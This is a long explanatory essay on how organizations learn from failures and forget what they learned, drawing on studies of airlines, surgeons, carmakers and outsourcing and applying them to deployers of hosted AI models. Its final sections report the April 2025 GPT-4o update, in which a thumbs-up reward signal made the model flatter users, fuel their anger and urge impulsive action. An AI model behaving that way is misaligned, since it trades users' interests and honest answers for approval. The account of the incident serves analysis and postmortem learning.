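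In *Learning from Complexity*, a study of American airlines, Haunschild and Sullivan (2002) tried several fixed ways of discounting old accidents instead of estimating the discount from the data. The best fit gave full weight to events from the previous year, two-thirds to those from two years before, one-third to those from three years before, and none to older events. This agrees with research measuring forgetting in shops and firms, but it doesn't prove that the airlines forgot, because an accident can also lose its value when the airline replaces the aircraft or procedure involved.

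### How chance can look like learning

A common version of this method can find learning in data that contain none. It leaves out forgetting and puts the total numbers of past successes and past failures into the same equation. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* shows this with simulated operations that fail purely by chance, one time in a hundred. In most of 1,000 such data sets, the method gave statistically significant results in which past failures seemed to prevent new failures and past successes seemed to cause them.

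Part of the reason is how the two counts change between failures. From the first operation after the fourth failure through the fifth failure, the count of past failures stays at four, while the count of past successes goes up by one with each success. The fifth failure therefore comes when the count of successes is at its highest for that run, which makes success look like the cause. Every run between two failures has this pattern, whatever made the operations fail. Running totals also drift instead of varying around a stable average, so the usual thresholds for statistical significance are wrong for them.

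The same paper applied the method to American liver transplants from 1989 to 2011, counting a death within a day of surgery as a failure. The results appeared to show strong learning, but the effect was about twice as large when the researchers assigned the deaths to patients at random. They then used a method that avoids the problem by looking only at the most recent operations. The normal risk of dying within a day was roughly 1 percent, and it was about 0.7 percentage points higher for the next patient at the same center after such a death. Deaths further back, up to ten operations earlier, made no clear difference.

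This result is discouraging, but it doesn't prove that the centers learned nothing. Two deaths in a row may reflect a run of difficult cases. Ten transplants take about three months on average, so the test would miss a lesson that took a center longer to work out. The paper lists the best-known studies of airlines, launches and heart surgeons among those with similar methods, but it doesn't claim to refute them, because each differs from the standard method in ways that may reduce the problem.

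### Varied accidents taught airlines more than numerous ones

Haunschild and Sullivan studied whether airlines learn more when their failures have varied causes. They examined the 1,346 accidents and incidents that 310 American airlines had between 1983 and 1997. An accident involves death, serious injury or substantial damage, while an incident is a lesser event that affected or could have affected safety, so some incidents were near misses.

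A repeated cause is hard to ignore, and a simple one is easier to understand and fix. But a simple cause also makes it tempting to blame the pilot and look no further, while several different causes may force investigators to look for an underlying problem.

Two people read the official accident reports and sorted the causes into 23 categories, such as pilot error, maintenance error and turbulence. Haunschild and Sullivan then measured the variety of causes in each accident with the formula H = −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of causes in each category. An accident with one cause scores 0. An accident with two mechanical faults and one pilot error scores 0.64, and one with a mechanical fault, a pilot error and a maintenance error scores 1.10. In one of the simpler accidents, on a Delta flight in 1995, turbulence injured a flight attendant who had not sat down when told to. Investigators attributed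 a more complex Southwest accident in 1997 to six causes, including birds in an engine, a wrongly aborted takeoff, an evacuation that a flight attendant ordered without telling the captain, and the airline's failure to train its crews together.

Airlines whose past failures were more varied later had fewer failures. Airlines averaged about four events per 100,000 departures. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within each event was associated with 0.88 fewer events, and the same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer. The number of past events mattered much less. An increase of one standard deviation, or about five events in the weighted count, was associated with only 0.2 fewer events, and this effect was no longer statistically significant once the equation included variety across events.

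An airline executive gave the researchers an example in which the airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. The accidents seemed unrelated, and either alone could have ended with a reprimand. But the airline looked into why both had happened and found that its emphasis on leaving on time had led the pilot and the mechanics to hurry.

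Airlines with a varied record later had fewer errors by pilots, flight attendants, ground crews and mechanics, and fewer failures of supervision. Variety had no effect on failures caused by faulty equipment. The airlines seem to have learned mainly about their own work, which a manufacturer could not have corrected for them. For an AI deployer, knowledge about its own work stays useful when the provider replaces the model.

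Another interpretation of the study is that a well-run airline may already have eliminated the causes that kept recurring, so that only unusual combinations remain. Its varied record would then be a result of good safety work rather than a reason for it. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest something similar to explain why causes became more varied across the industry over the period. Variety across events also correlated strongly with the number of events (0.82), which makes the two effects harder to separate. The researchers knew how airlines investigated their accidents only from what executives told them. However, they used a three-year window instead of a running total, so the statistical problem with running totals should affect their results less.

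### Failures elsewhere

Haunschild and Sullivan found that varied failures benefited specialist airlines, which fly few types of aircraft, but not generalists, which fly many. When they divided the airlines in different ways, only the large major carriers failed to benefit. Generalists instead became safer as the whole industry gained experience, but that experience did little for specialists.

Haunschild and Sullivan take this to mean that generalists learn from other airlines' failures. They suggest that generalists have better access to information from the industry and are more likely to have departments that analyze it, as the theory of absorptive capacity would predict. But they measured industry experience by the total miles passengers had flown on all airlines. That total rises steadily as aircraft and weather forecasts improve and rules become stricter, so it cannot show whether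 airlines learned from others' accidents or received improvements that others made.

If the second explanation is right, the result supports the division-of-labor hypothesis. The large carriers had 1.18 events per 100,000 departures, compared with 8.78 for medium-sized regional airlines. The large carriers may have become safe mostly through improvements from outside, and their own varied failures seem to have added little.

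An airline can also ignore what another has learned. In 1995, British Airways recommended changes to the Concorde's water deflector. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made those changes.

*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure*, a study of heart surgeons by KC, Staats and Gino, has a better measure of other people's failures. It covers 6,516 operations by 71 surgeons in Massachusetts between 1999 and 2009, using a fairly new technique for bypassing a blocked artery while the heart keeps beating. An operation counted as a failure if the patient died in the hospital, as about 3 percent did. The researchers predicted each patient's risk of death from the earlier successes and failures of the surgeon and of colleagues at the same hospital, adjusting for the patient's health and for lasting differences between surgeons and between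 hospitals. They used simple running totals of these successes and failures, which is equivalent to setting d at 1.

Each earlier death among a surgeon's own patients was associated with about 19 percent higher odds that the next patient would die. Each earlier success was associated with about 0.7 percent lower odds, which adds up because successes are far more common. Each death among colleagues' patients was associated with 3.5 percent lower odds, while colleagues' successes made no detectable difference.

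KC and colleagues explain this with attribution theory, which deals with how people explain events. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances, such as an unusually sick patient, and other people's failures on what those people did. A surgeon may therefore look for a mistake to avoid in a colleague's failed operation but not in their own. Surgeons did better after their own failures if their colleagues had failed more often or if they themselves had more successes. But a surgeon needed an estimated 275 successes before another failure was associated with better results rather than worse. That is about three times the average number of operations per surgeon in the data.

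The statistical problem described above is unlikely to explain the finding about a surgeon's own failures, because in random data past failures look helpful, and here they looked harmful. Hidden differences between patients are a more serious concern. If some surgeons increasingly took on risky patients in ways the records don't capture, more of their patients would die both before and after any given date. KC and colleagues found no link between a surgeon's earlier failures and the measured risk of later patients, but acknowledge they can't rule out unmeasured risk.

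The benefit of colleagues' failures is less certain, since it was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level. The researchers also did not know what surgeons had heard about one another's cases. As a check on their main result, they added the results of surgeons at other hospitals and found no significant effect of either failures or successes there, though this is weak evidence that there is none. Still, the contrast is plausible, because a surgeon can ask a colleague at the same hospital what went wrong but may never hear about a death at another. Deployers are usually like surgeons at different hospitals, in that they may never hear about one another's failures unless someone takes on the work that INPO did for nuclear plants.

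Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures?*, also studied surgeons who perform bypass operations, with somewhat more hopeful results. Surgeons learned from their own failures up to a point, then stopped learning from further ones. Park said in a statement from Carnegie Mellon University that repeated failures can both help and harm learning. A patient's death is a much heavier burden than a misread form, so this limit may not apply to milder failures. But the study is evidence against the idea that more exposure to failure always builds more skill, which a simple version of the lost-experience hypothesis requires.

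### Large failures and small ones

Large failures get attention and resources. After the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators reviewed 30,000 documents and conducted more than 200 interviews within months, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. No organization can do this for every minor fault. But a large failure also gives people more reason to defend themselves. Sim Sitkin, an organizational scholar, has argued that people learn better from small failures because these reveal a weakness without making people defensive.

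Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to learn?*, examined this question using records of orbital launches around the world from 1957 to 2004. The study used earlier successes and failures to predict whether a launch would fail. Organizations improved more after failures than after successes, and they learned more from larger failures. They also lost knowledge gained from failure more slowly than knowledge gained from success, so d in the stock model was higher for failures. How well organizations learned depended on the experience they already had, much as Cohen and Levinthal would have expected.

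This study deserves more caution than the one on surgeons. Its main result, that failures help more than successes, points in the same direction as the false result the standard method produces from random data. The study's other variables may have reduced this problem but not necessarily removed it. There is also more than one possible reason why large failures would teach more. KC and colleagues speculate that the manager in charge may lose their job after a large failure, leaving people who watched someone else fail. In that case the organization could improve even though the person who failed learned nothing. Or large failures may teach more only because they are investigated thoroughly, so an equally thorough investigation of a small failure would teach as much.

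Across all airlines in Haunschild and Sullivan, those whose past events had been more severe went on to have more events. Specialist airlines, however, had fewer events after severe ones. So severity alone did not reliably lead to improvement, although some airlines may have had severe accidents because they were less safe to begin with.

Failed launches are also harder to overlook than most AI failures. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes launching as a field where failures are prominent and hard to conceal. Each of the insurer's wrong dates looked like a small clerical error and was easy to overlook. If large failures do teach more than small ones, a provider that quietly repairs small faults may deprive each deployer of only a little learning. But someone first has to recognize which faults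 are small, and nobody at the insurer had added up the rejected claims.

### Investigating and acting

An organization may learn more from a failure if it chooses to deal with it. Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, tested this with every recall between 1966 and 1999 by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States. A carmaker can recall cars voluntarily or because it has to. Some theories predict that companies learn more from voluntary recalls, since people analyze a problem more carefully when they have chosen to address it and react defensively when they have not. Others predict that companies learn more from forced recalls, because outside pressure can jolt a complacent company into a thorough search.

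Carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from involuntary ones, as measured by the fall in later involuntary recalls. The researchers attribute this at least partly to shallower learning after involuntary recalls. The effect differed between generalist and specialist carmakers, as it did with the airlines.

A company that recalls its cars early leaves fewer defects for the authorities to act on, so its involuntary recalls would fall even if its engineers had learned nothing. Companies that recall cars voluntarily may also be better run in general. The study concerns carmakers, which correspond to AI providers, and in both kinds of recall the carmaker had to deal with the defect. The study therefore suggests that a provider might learn less from a fix that a regulator forces on it, but it is only a loose analogy for a deployer that receives a fix it never asked for. Such a deployer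 doesn't have to do anything, so it has even less reason to analyze the problem than a carmaker under orders.

*Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) shows what people do with failures when they have to cope with them on their own. It draws on 239 hours of watching 26 nurses at nine hospitals, all but one chosen for their reputation for excellent nursing. The researchers saw 194 failures. Of these, 166 were problems such as missing medicines, broken equipment or a regular meal for a diabetic patient, and 28 were errors, meaning tasks that someone did wrongly or unnecessarily.

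Tucker and Edmondson distinguish between two responses to a problem. In *first-order problem solving*, a worker gets around the problem to finish the task but does nothing about its cause. One nurse, for example, ran out of clean linen and took some from another unit, which could then run short. In *second-order problem solving*, the worker also acts on the cause, such as by telling the people responsible or proposing a change. When an intensive care nurse wrongly left a special bed on another ward, a nurse there returned it and also called the intensive care unit's manager to keep it from happening again.

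Tucker and Edmondson counted anything that drew attention to a problem as second-order problem solving. Even by this generous standard, only 7 percent of the nurses' responses qualified, and the rest were first-order. The nurses were competent and hardworking, and most of those observed for a full shift stayed late without pay to finish their work. But they had little time, their profession valued solving problems alone, and most of those interviewed thought their managers expected it. Several also found it satisfying to get around obstacles. The nurses lost about 33 minutes per shift to failures that the hospital could have prevented.

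These hospitals had plenty of experience with failures, and no central fixes took that experience away, yet they learned little. This strengthens the earlier doubt about the lost-experience hypothesis, since the insurer's handlers also did first-order problem solving. The study is limited because more than a third of the observation took place at one small hospital, and the researchers did not measure whether problems became rarer where nurses reported them.

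Most of the problems began outside the nurse's own unit, and about nine in ten involved a breakdown in passing on information or materials. A nurse could not reorganize the pharmacy or the supply department, just as a deployer cannot repair a provider's model. For both, second-order problem solving largely means telling the people who can make the repair, and perhaps changing one's own checks. Whether people keep reporting problems depends on what happens afterwards. One nurse said colleagues used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." A provider that listened and fixed the problem centrally, but told no one, could discourage reporting in the same way. If the insurer's handlers had reported the wrong dates and the errors had then stopped, they would not have known whether their report had helped.

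## What organizations forget when others do the technical work

Research on outsourcing compares organizations that do their own technical work with organizations that buy it, which the studies of airlines, launches, surgeons and carmakers did not do. It therefore comes closer to testing whether a customer knows less once a supplier takes over. Outsourcing is not quite the same as a central fix, though, because a supplier usually takes over the whole job and not only the repair of faults.

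A customer that hands over technical work could lose its staff's *hands-on skill* at that work. It could also lose *knowledge of causes*, such as the fact that two similar values side by side confuse the insurer's model, or *the ability to judge a supplier*, including whether a repair has worked. People can have one of these without the others. A restaurant critic can judge a meal without being able to cook it, and a cook can make a good sauce for years without knowing why it occasionally separates. A study that finds a decline in one is therefore only weak evidence about the others.

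### Banks that bought their internet banking

When banks began to offer services over the internet, they could build the technology themselves or outsource some or all of it. Weigelt (2009), in *The impact of outsourcing new technologies on integrative capabilities and performance*, examined how this choice affected them later. A bank that buys a technology still has to fit it into its own operations. Weigelt calls the capacity to do this, and to build on the technology afterwards, "integrative capabilities".

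Weigelt argues that heavy outsourcing can weaken this capacity because staff learn less by doing, the bank invests less internally, and people have fewer chances to apply tacit knowledge, which they gain from practice and cannot fully put into words. For example, when a bank builds its own online loan application, it has to find out how its branches deal with incomplete forms and unusual customers. If it buys a standard application instead, it may not find out until customers complain.

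Weigelt tested the argument with survey and archival data on banks. Greater reliance on outsourcing hurt performance, but less so at banks that had experience with an earlier, related technology. This difference fits Cohen and Levinthal's theory and suggests that an insurer that has run its own statistical models would lose less by buying an AI model than one that never has.

However, the banks chose how much to outsource, and those with weak technical staff had more reason to do it. They might have done badly with internet banking even if they had built it themselves. It's also unclear from poor performance alone which ability a bank lacked. Integrative capability overlaps with hands-on skill and knowledge of the bank's own processes, but a bank could fit a vendor's software into its work well and still be unable to check the vendor's repairs.

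Any customer of a hosted AI model has already outsourced the model. Weigelt's result is relevant to that decision, but much less to how the provider should handle faults afterwards.

### Engine makers that know more than they make

Outsourcing need not reduce a customer's knowledge if the customer is willing to pay to keep it. Aircraft engine makers buy important parts from specialists, but still employ engineers who understand the technology behind parts the company no longer makes. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001) studied how engine control systems developed in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, and concluded that firms that combine many technologies need to know more than their own production requires.

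One reason is that the technologies in a product advance at different speeds. If an engine's electronics improve faster than its mechanical parts, someone has to decide when a new electronic controller is worth adopting and what else must change to suit it. Another is that parts can affect each other in ways nobody predicted. A controller might meet its specification and still cause trouble with a particular fuel pump. Each supplier knows its own part, so the engine maker may be the only one able to work out how the two interact.

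With this knowledge, an engine maker can coordinate what Brusoni and colleagues call a loosely coupled network, in which suppliers specialize in their own parts and the engine maker can still fit them together. *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks* (Brusoni and Prencipe, 2001) criticizes earlier research for assuming that a firm that decides to buy a part has also decided to give up the knowledge behind it. The paper treats these as separate decisions.

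The same reasons help show when the extra knowledge is worth its cost. An elevator changes slowly and rarely interferes with anything else in an office, so the tenants would gain little from employing an elevator engineer. A hosted AI model can change several times a year while the insurer's forms stay the same, and it is hard to predict how a change will affect a particular form. Both the different rates of change and the unpredictable effects give the insurer reason to understand the model even though it doesn't build it.

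But an engine maker can spread the cost of its engineers over expensive products whose failure could kill people. A small insurer can't, and it doesn't need a team that understands neural networks as well as the provider. It would probably do better to keep a set of difficult forms with the correct answers and test the provider's model on them, much as some hospitals check a vendor's prediction model on their own patients.

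The engine makers gave up some hands-on work but kept knowledge of causes and the ability to judge suppliers. This is good evidence that a firm can keep such knowledge without doing all the work itself. It is weaker evidence that keeping the knowledge benefits the firm, because the study explains why firms need it but does not compare engine makers that kept it with otherwise similar ones that did not.

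### What passes between customers of the same supplier

An organization that can't keep much knowledge of its own might hope to get it from others with the same supplier. Pizza franchises are one way to test this, since stores with different owners work under the same brand. Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, collected weekly data over a year and a half on 36 stores in southwestern Pennsylvania, all franchises of one corporation but owned by ten franchisees.

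The unit cost of production fell significantly as stores gained experience, but the knowledge behind this faded rapidly, so d in the stock model described earlier would be well below 1. Stores also learned from other stores with the same owner, but not from stores with different owners, even though they shared a franchisor. An owner of several stores has good reason to carry an idea from one to another, but little reason to give it to a competitor. Organizations that use the same AI model resemble stores with different owners, or surgeons at different hospitals.

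Even stores with the same owner may not learn from each other if they are far apart. In *Franchising, Ownership, and Experience*, Kalnins and Mayer (2004) used data on failures of pizza restaurants in Texas and found that restaurants benefited from experience their owner had already gained nearby, but not from experience gained far away. They had expected owners' knowledge to be largely tacit and specific to a place, and franchisors' knowledge to transfer more easily because franchisors usually write it down. If the same is true of AI, a hospital may learn little from a failure at a hospital with different patients unless somebody records the conditions that caused it.

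*The dynamic value of hierarchy* compared establishments that left a franchise with those that stayed, to examine what a central organization contributes. Those that left drifted from the standard routine and failed to adopt innovations. According to the study, a franchisor both enforces the routine and keeps revising it as circumstances change. This division of labor is an advantage while the relationship lasts, but it becomes a weakness if the relationship ends and the establishment has never learned to revise the routine itself. Some of the drift may have been deliberate, though, because owners may leave a franchise to run things their own way.

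These studies inferred knowledge from costs, closures and behavior, and did not test what the staff knew. The falling costs in Pennsylvania mainly reflect hands-on skill, and are almost no evidence of whether a store manager could explain a failure or judge the franchisor's advice.

### How much organizations really forget

Rising costs are also an unreliable sign of forgetting, because costs can rise for many other reasons. American shipbuilding in the Second World War was a well-known example of rapid forgetting until Thompson (2007) re-estimated it using primary records from the National Archives, which made it possible to account for changes in the mix of ships being built. Thompson found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had reported, and possibly none.

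Aircraft production was another standard example, partly because of an influential study of Lockheed. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes how the economists Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski reexamined it by comparing production costs before and after strikes, during which workers would be expected to lose practice. Costs rose slightly around the strikes, then quickly returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had replaced the strikers on the production line, so the organization had kept the knowledge even if individual workers had forgotten some of it.

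The economists then built a model that included parts shortages, strikes and the number of aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because airlines may ask the manufacturer to take replacement parts from unfinished planes. These factors explained most of what earlier researchers had attributed to forgetting. Two of the three economists had worked at McDonnell Douglas, which made one of the aircraft, so they knew what had happened on the assembly line when production slowed.

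The two reanalyses are a good reason not to assume that a deployer's knowledge will vanish within months, although neither covered pizza stores, which may well forget faster than shipyards. They also suggest that an organization can keep knowledge through a long interruption if someone who stays has done the work, as the managers had during the strikes.

More recent evidence suggests a moderate rate of loss. In *Does Organizational Forgetting Affect Vendor Quality Performance?*, Agrawal and Muthulingam analyzed 2,732 quality improvement initiatives at 295 vendors of a car manufacturer. Forgetting affected 16 percent of the vendors' quality gains from production experience and 13 percent of their gains from targeted improvement efforts, according to the University of Illinois. Agrawal advises revisiting a fix from time to time, since changes in the product or in how a vendor makes it can undo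 the improvement.

In this case the suppliers were the ones who forgot. An AI provider could also forget, and a later update could bring back a fault the provider had once fixed. A deployer that had kept the failed cases would have a chance of noticing, so deployers have some reason to keep them even after a fix has worked.

How knowledge disappears also affects which remedy might work. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, studied ambulance companies and separated the effect of staff leaving from the effect of skills decaying in those who stay. They found sizable skill decay. A written record could help the insurer if a handler has left. But if the remaining handler can no longer read difficult forms quickly, regular practice might restore that skill, while a record won't.

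### Losing old knowledge and never keeping the new

All of this research deals with knowledge that an organization once had. Martin de Holan and Phillips (2004), in *Remembrance of Things Past?*, took a broader view of forgetting, based on case studies of international alliances between companies. An organization can lose established knowledge, which they call memory decay, or learn something new and lose it before it becomes established, which they call failure to capture. With a colleague, they also presented this view to managers in *Managing Organizational Forgetting*, in MIT Sloan Management Review.

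Nobody at the insurer turned what the two handlers noticed about the dates into a record or a procedure, and the central fix then removed the reason to create one. The knowledge was never captured, so forgetting slowly would not have helped. The studies of ships and aircraft are therefore less reassuring about central fixes than they might seem, because a deployer can be excellent at keeping old knowledge and still capture nothing from faults that disappear overnight. A habit of writing down odd results while they are still happening could help.

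Broekema (2025), in *Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context*, makes a similar distinction by analogy with two kinds of amnesia. An organization with retrograde amnesia can no longer recall old lessons but can still learn new ones. An organization with anterograde amnesia remembers old lessons but cannot acquire and keep new ones, so it resembles a firm in lockout. In this conceptual article, Broekema also criticizes research for concentrating on how organizations acquire lessons and neglecting how they keep them.

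*In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles, 2011) points out that an organization can also keep a procedure and lose the reason for it. Suppose the insurer had made a rule that a person must check every form with two dates. Five years and several models later, the staff might still follow the rule without knowing what it was for. They would then be unable to tell whether the new model had made it unnecessary or whether it should cover invoices too.

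Records can fail in the same way. At the glassmaker Pilkington, old records were stored in boxes whose barcodes identified who had deposited them but not what was inside. Anyone looking for information had to know who had probably worked on the subject, and that person might have left or died.

Easterby-Smith and Lyles nevertheless argue that forgetting is often useful because it makes outdated practices easier to abandon. This applies to AI too, since a workaround for an old model can waste time or cause errors with a new one. They also warn that people can use forgetting to avoid responsibility for past mistakes. A silent fix could make this easier for both the provider, which does not have to describe its error, and the insurer, which does not have to find out how many claims it wrongly rejected.

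### Doctors who got used to help

The best-known evidence that AI itself can erode skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the large bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as they work. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, published in The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how well doctors did without the AI after getting used to it.

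Researchers studied four centers in Poland that introduced AI at the end of 2021. Doctors then used it for some colonoscopies but not others, depending on the examination date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 percent of 648 after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors were experienced, each having performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

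The study was observational and had no comparison group of centers that went without AI over the same months, so something else may have changed. Venet Osmani, who researches clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed to the workload. The centers did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, counting those with and without AI, and tired or hurried doctors may have missed more.

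The study's detection rate with AI supports this doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, which was also below the 28.4 percent they found before AI was introduced. AI usually raises detection in randomized trials, so the patients or the working conditions had probably changed too. That could account for part of the drop in examinations without AI.

Three months is also a short time for such experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the skill but fallen into the habit of searching less carefully because they expected the AI to point things out. Such a habit might be easier to reverse, but it would do the same harm to patients on a day without AI.

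The study measured only one part of the doctors' hands-on skill. It did not test whether they knew which adenomas the AI tended to miss, or whether they would have noticed if an update had made it worse. Losing hands-on skill could weaken these abilities too, because a doctor who overlooks an adenoma cannot notice that the AI also missed it. But the AI in this study did part of the doctors' daily work. When a provider fixes a fault in the AI centrally, doctors lose much less practice, so the study is better evidence about the effects of relying on AI than about the effects of how providers repair it.

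### Learning from AI instead of only relying on it

Rohde (2026), in *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility*, describes how an organization could lose skills without noticing. AI produces plausible work, and managers conclude that it has replaced the ability needed to do it. They hire fewer people and rely more on outside platforms. The organization loses tacit knowledge and stops training beginners, and the loss becomes obvious only when something breaks. Rohde calls the managers' mistaken impression "capability masking" and the later loss "capability erosion". The paper combines earlier research on software and labor markets and has no new data, so it offers a plausible mechanism but no estimate of how often it occurs.

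Rohde cites a 2025 randomized trial that is relevant to judging a supplier. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, had experienced programmers work on their own large software projects with and without AI tools. They took 19 percent longer with the tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But the trial still shows that skilled people who know their projects well can misjudge whether a tool helps them. So an insurer that wants to know whether a fix worked would do better to rerun old forms than to ask the handlers how well the model seems to be working.

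Relying on AI may not always erode an organization's knowledge. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) examines predictive maintenance, in which AI warns that a machine is likely to fail so that technicians can service it in time. Herrmann derives ten ways of organizing this work from two case studies. In some of them, specialists interpret the AI's output together, adapt their workflows and refine rules for improving the system. Staff can then use each warning to discuss how their machines fail, and what they learn can remain useful after the model is replaced.

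Herrmann stresses that this takes effort and that managers need convincing that it is worthwhile. Written instructions are not enough, because people follow new rules only as far as the rules become part of everyday practice. The chapter describes different ways of working but does not measure what technicians knew before and after. A sorting test like the one suggested for the insurer's operators, using old warnings instead of old forms, could show whether the technicians had learned anything.

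The technicians also have an advantage over the insurer's handlers because they can usually inspect the machine a warning points to and find out whether the AI was right. The handlers have nothing to inspect when the provider fixes a fault centrally without telling them. They see only that the wrong dates have stopped. To learn from the fault in the way Herrmann describes, they would need to have saved some of the misread forms, or the provider would have to tell them what it had changed.

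## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the spring of 2025 OpenAI told customers what it had changed in GPT-4o, but only after it had withdrawn the change. GPT-4o was then the model behind ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which 500 million people used each week. An update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it favored pleasing answers over good ones. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then a much longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

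### Why the update passed its tests

Part of training a chatbot is scoring answers the model writes and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score combines several *reward signals*, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them.

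An invented example shows how this can change which answer wins. Suppose a blunt answer scores 8 for quality and 4 for popularity, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9. If quality makes up 80 percent of the total, the blunt answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. If quality makes up only half, the flattering answer wins by 7.5 to 6. OpenAI's early assessment was that something similar had happened. The new signal and several other changes, including fresher data and better use of what ChatGPT remembers about a user, had each looked beneficial individually but had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

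Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, had experts chat with the model, and gave it to a small number of users to compare with the old version. The automated tests looked good and the users seemed to like the update. Some of the expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it on the strength of the other results and later called this the wrong decision. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it largely measured whether people liked the answers, and the update had made the model better at giving answers people liked.

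### The case for central fixes

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal data had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the faulty version was gone about five days after the first users got it.

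Two engineers at Babcock and Wilcox wanted to send the operators a warning, but it had still not left the company after nearly seventeen months. OpenAI could repair ChatGPT without users having to receive a warning, understand it or install anything, so a small charity with no technical staff got the same repair as a bank, at the same time. OpenAI could also restore the old version without waiting for a diagnosis, and it was still working out the causes when it published the second post.

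Deployers probably could not have done this themselves. People tend to report answers that annoy them, and many users enjoyed the flattering ones. A provider can also see patterns in the feedback of millions of users that would look like chance in a single office. The division-of-labor hypothesis looks right for a fault like this one. Any experience deployers missed by not having to cope with it for longer was probably worth little compared with the harm they avoided.

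But central control had also delivered the fault to everyone within two days. If customers had installed the update themselves, many would still have been on the old version when the complaints began. The speed of a central fix therefore partly just offsets the speed at which a central update can spread a mistake. This fault was also easy to repair, because it was a few days old and a better earlier version was available. The insurer's model, by contrast, had misread dates for five weeks before anyone fixed it, and its provider might have had no earlier version that read them correctly.

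### What a deployer could learn from the posts

The software developer Simon Willison had criticized the first post as "relatively thin", but the second reminded him of a good postmortem of a service outage (Willison, 2025). Much of the second post's value is in explaining causes that only the provider could know, such as how the reward signals interacted and what the testers had thought. A deployer can't inspect or change any of this.

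A deployer could, however, test for the signs of the fault without knowing anything about reward signals. The insurer could give the model the same claim twice, once saying that the handler thinks the company should pay and once saying that the handler thinks it should refuse. If the recommendation changes to match the handler's opinion, the model is sycophantic in a way that matters to the insurer. But the insurer would have had to invent this test itself, because OpenAI described the signs in general terms. Neither post includes an example conversation or a measurement of how often the model flattered people.

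The second post would probably help most with anticipating related faults. A deployer that chooses between two prompts or models by asking its staff which answers they prefer could make OpenAI's mistake on a smaller scale. The post also gives managers a reason to listen when an experienced operator finds a model slightly off but can't say why. It would help least with auditing, because the faulty version was gone from ChatGPT by the time the post came out. Only organizations that had saved some of its answers could compare them with those of the restored version.

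OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the effects to be subtle, and that its release notes had contained too little information. It promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and to explain their known limitations. Even without an explanation of causes, an announcement can help operators connect odd answers with a change made that week.

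### Pinned versions and moving names

Whether the update reached a deployer depended on how the deployer used the model. Employees who used ChatGPT directly got it. A company that builds a model into its own software normally uses the provider's API, which lets the software send requests to the model, and each request names a model. Some names include a date. A deployer that asks for gpt-4o-2024-11-20 has pinned its version and should get the same model every time. Others are moving names, which the provider can point to a newer model at any time. One of these, chatgpt-4o-latest, followed the version in ChatGPT.

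OpenAI did not mention API customers in either post. Deployers that used a model name that OpenAI redirects to newer versions may well have received both the flattering update and the fix, but those that had pinned a version should not have been affected.

Pinning makes a central fix more like an old-fashioned patch, because the deployer decides when to take it and can audit it first. But a pinned version keeps its faults. If the insurer had pinned the model that misread dates, and the repair had come in a new version, the insurer would have kept rejecting valid claims until someone decided to switch.

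Moving names have the opposite problem, because a model can change a great deal while the deployer's software looks the same. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same moving name, two months apart. In long conversations, the balance of harmful to helpful behavior had reversed by the second test.

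### GPT-4's changing answers in 2023

The best-known study of such changes predates this update, and it set off an argument about what had changed. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and its predecessor, GPT-3.5. When the task was to decide whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent. The March version followed the prompt's instruction to think step by step, writing 638 characters on average. The June version did not follow it, wrote about four characters, and nearly always answered that the number was not prime.

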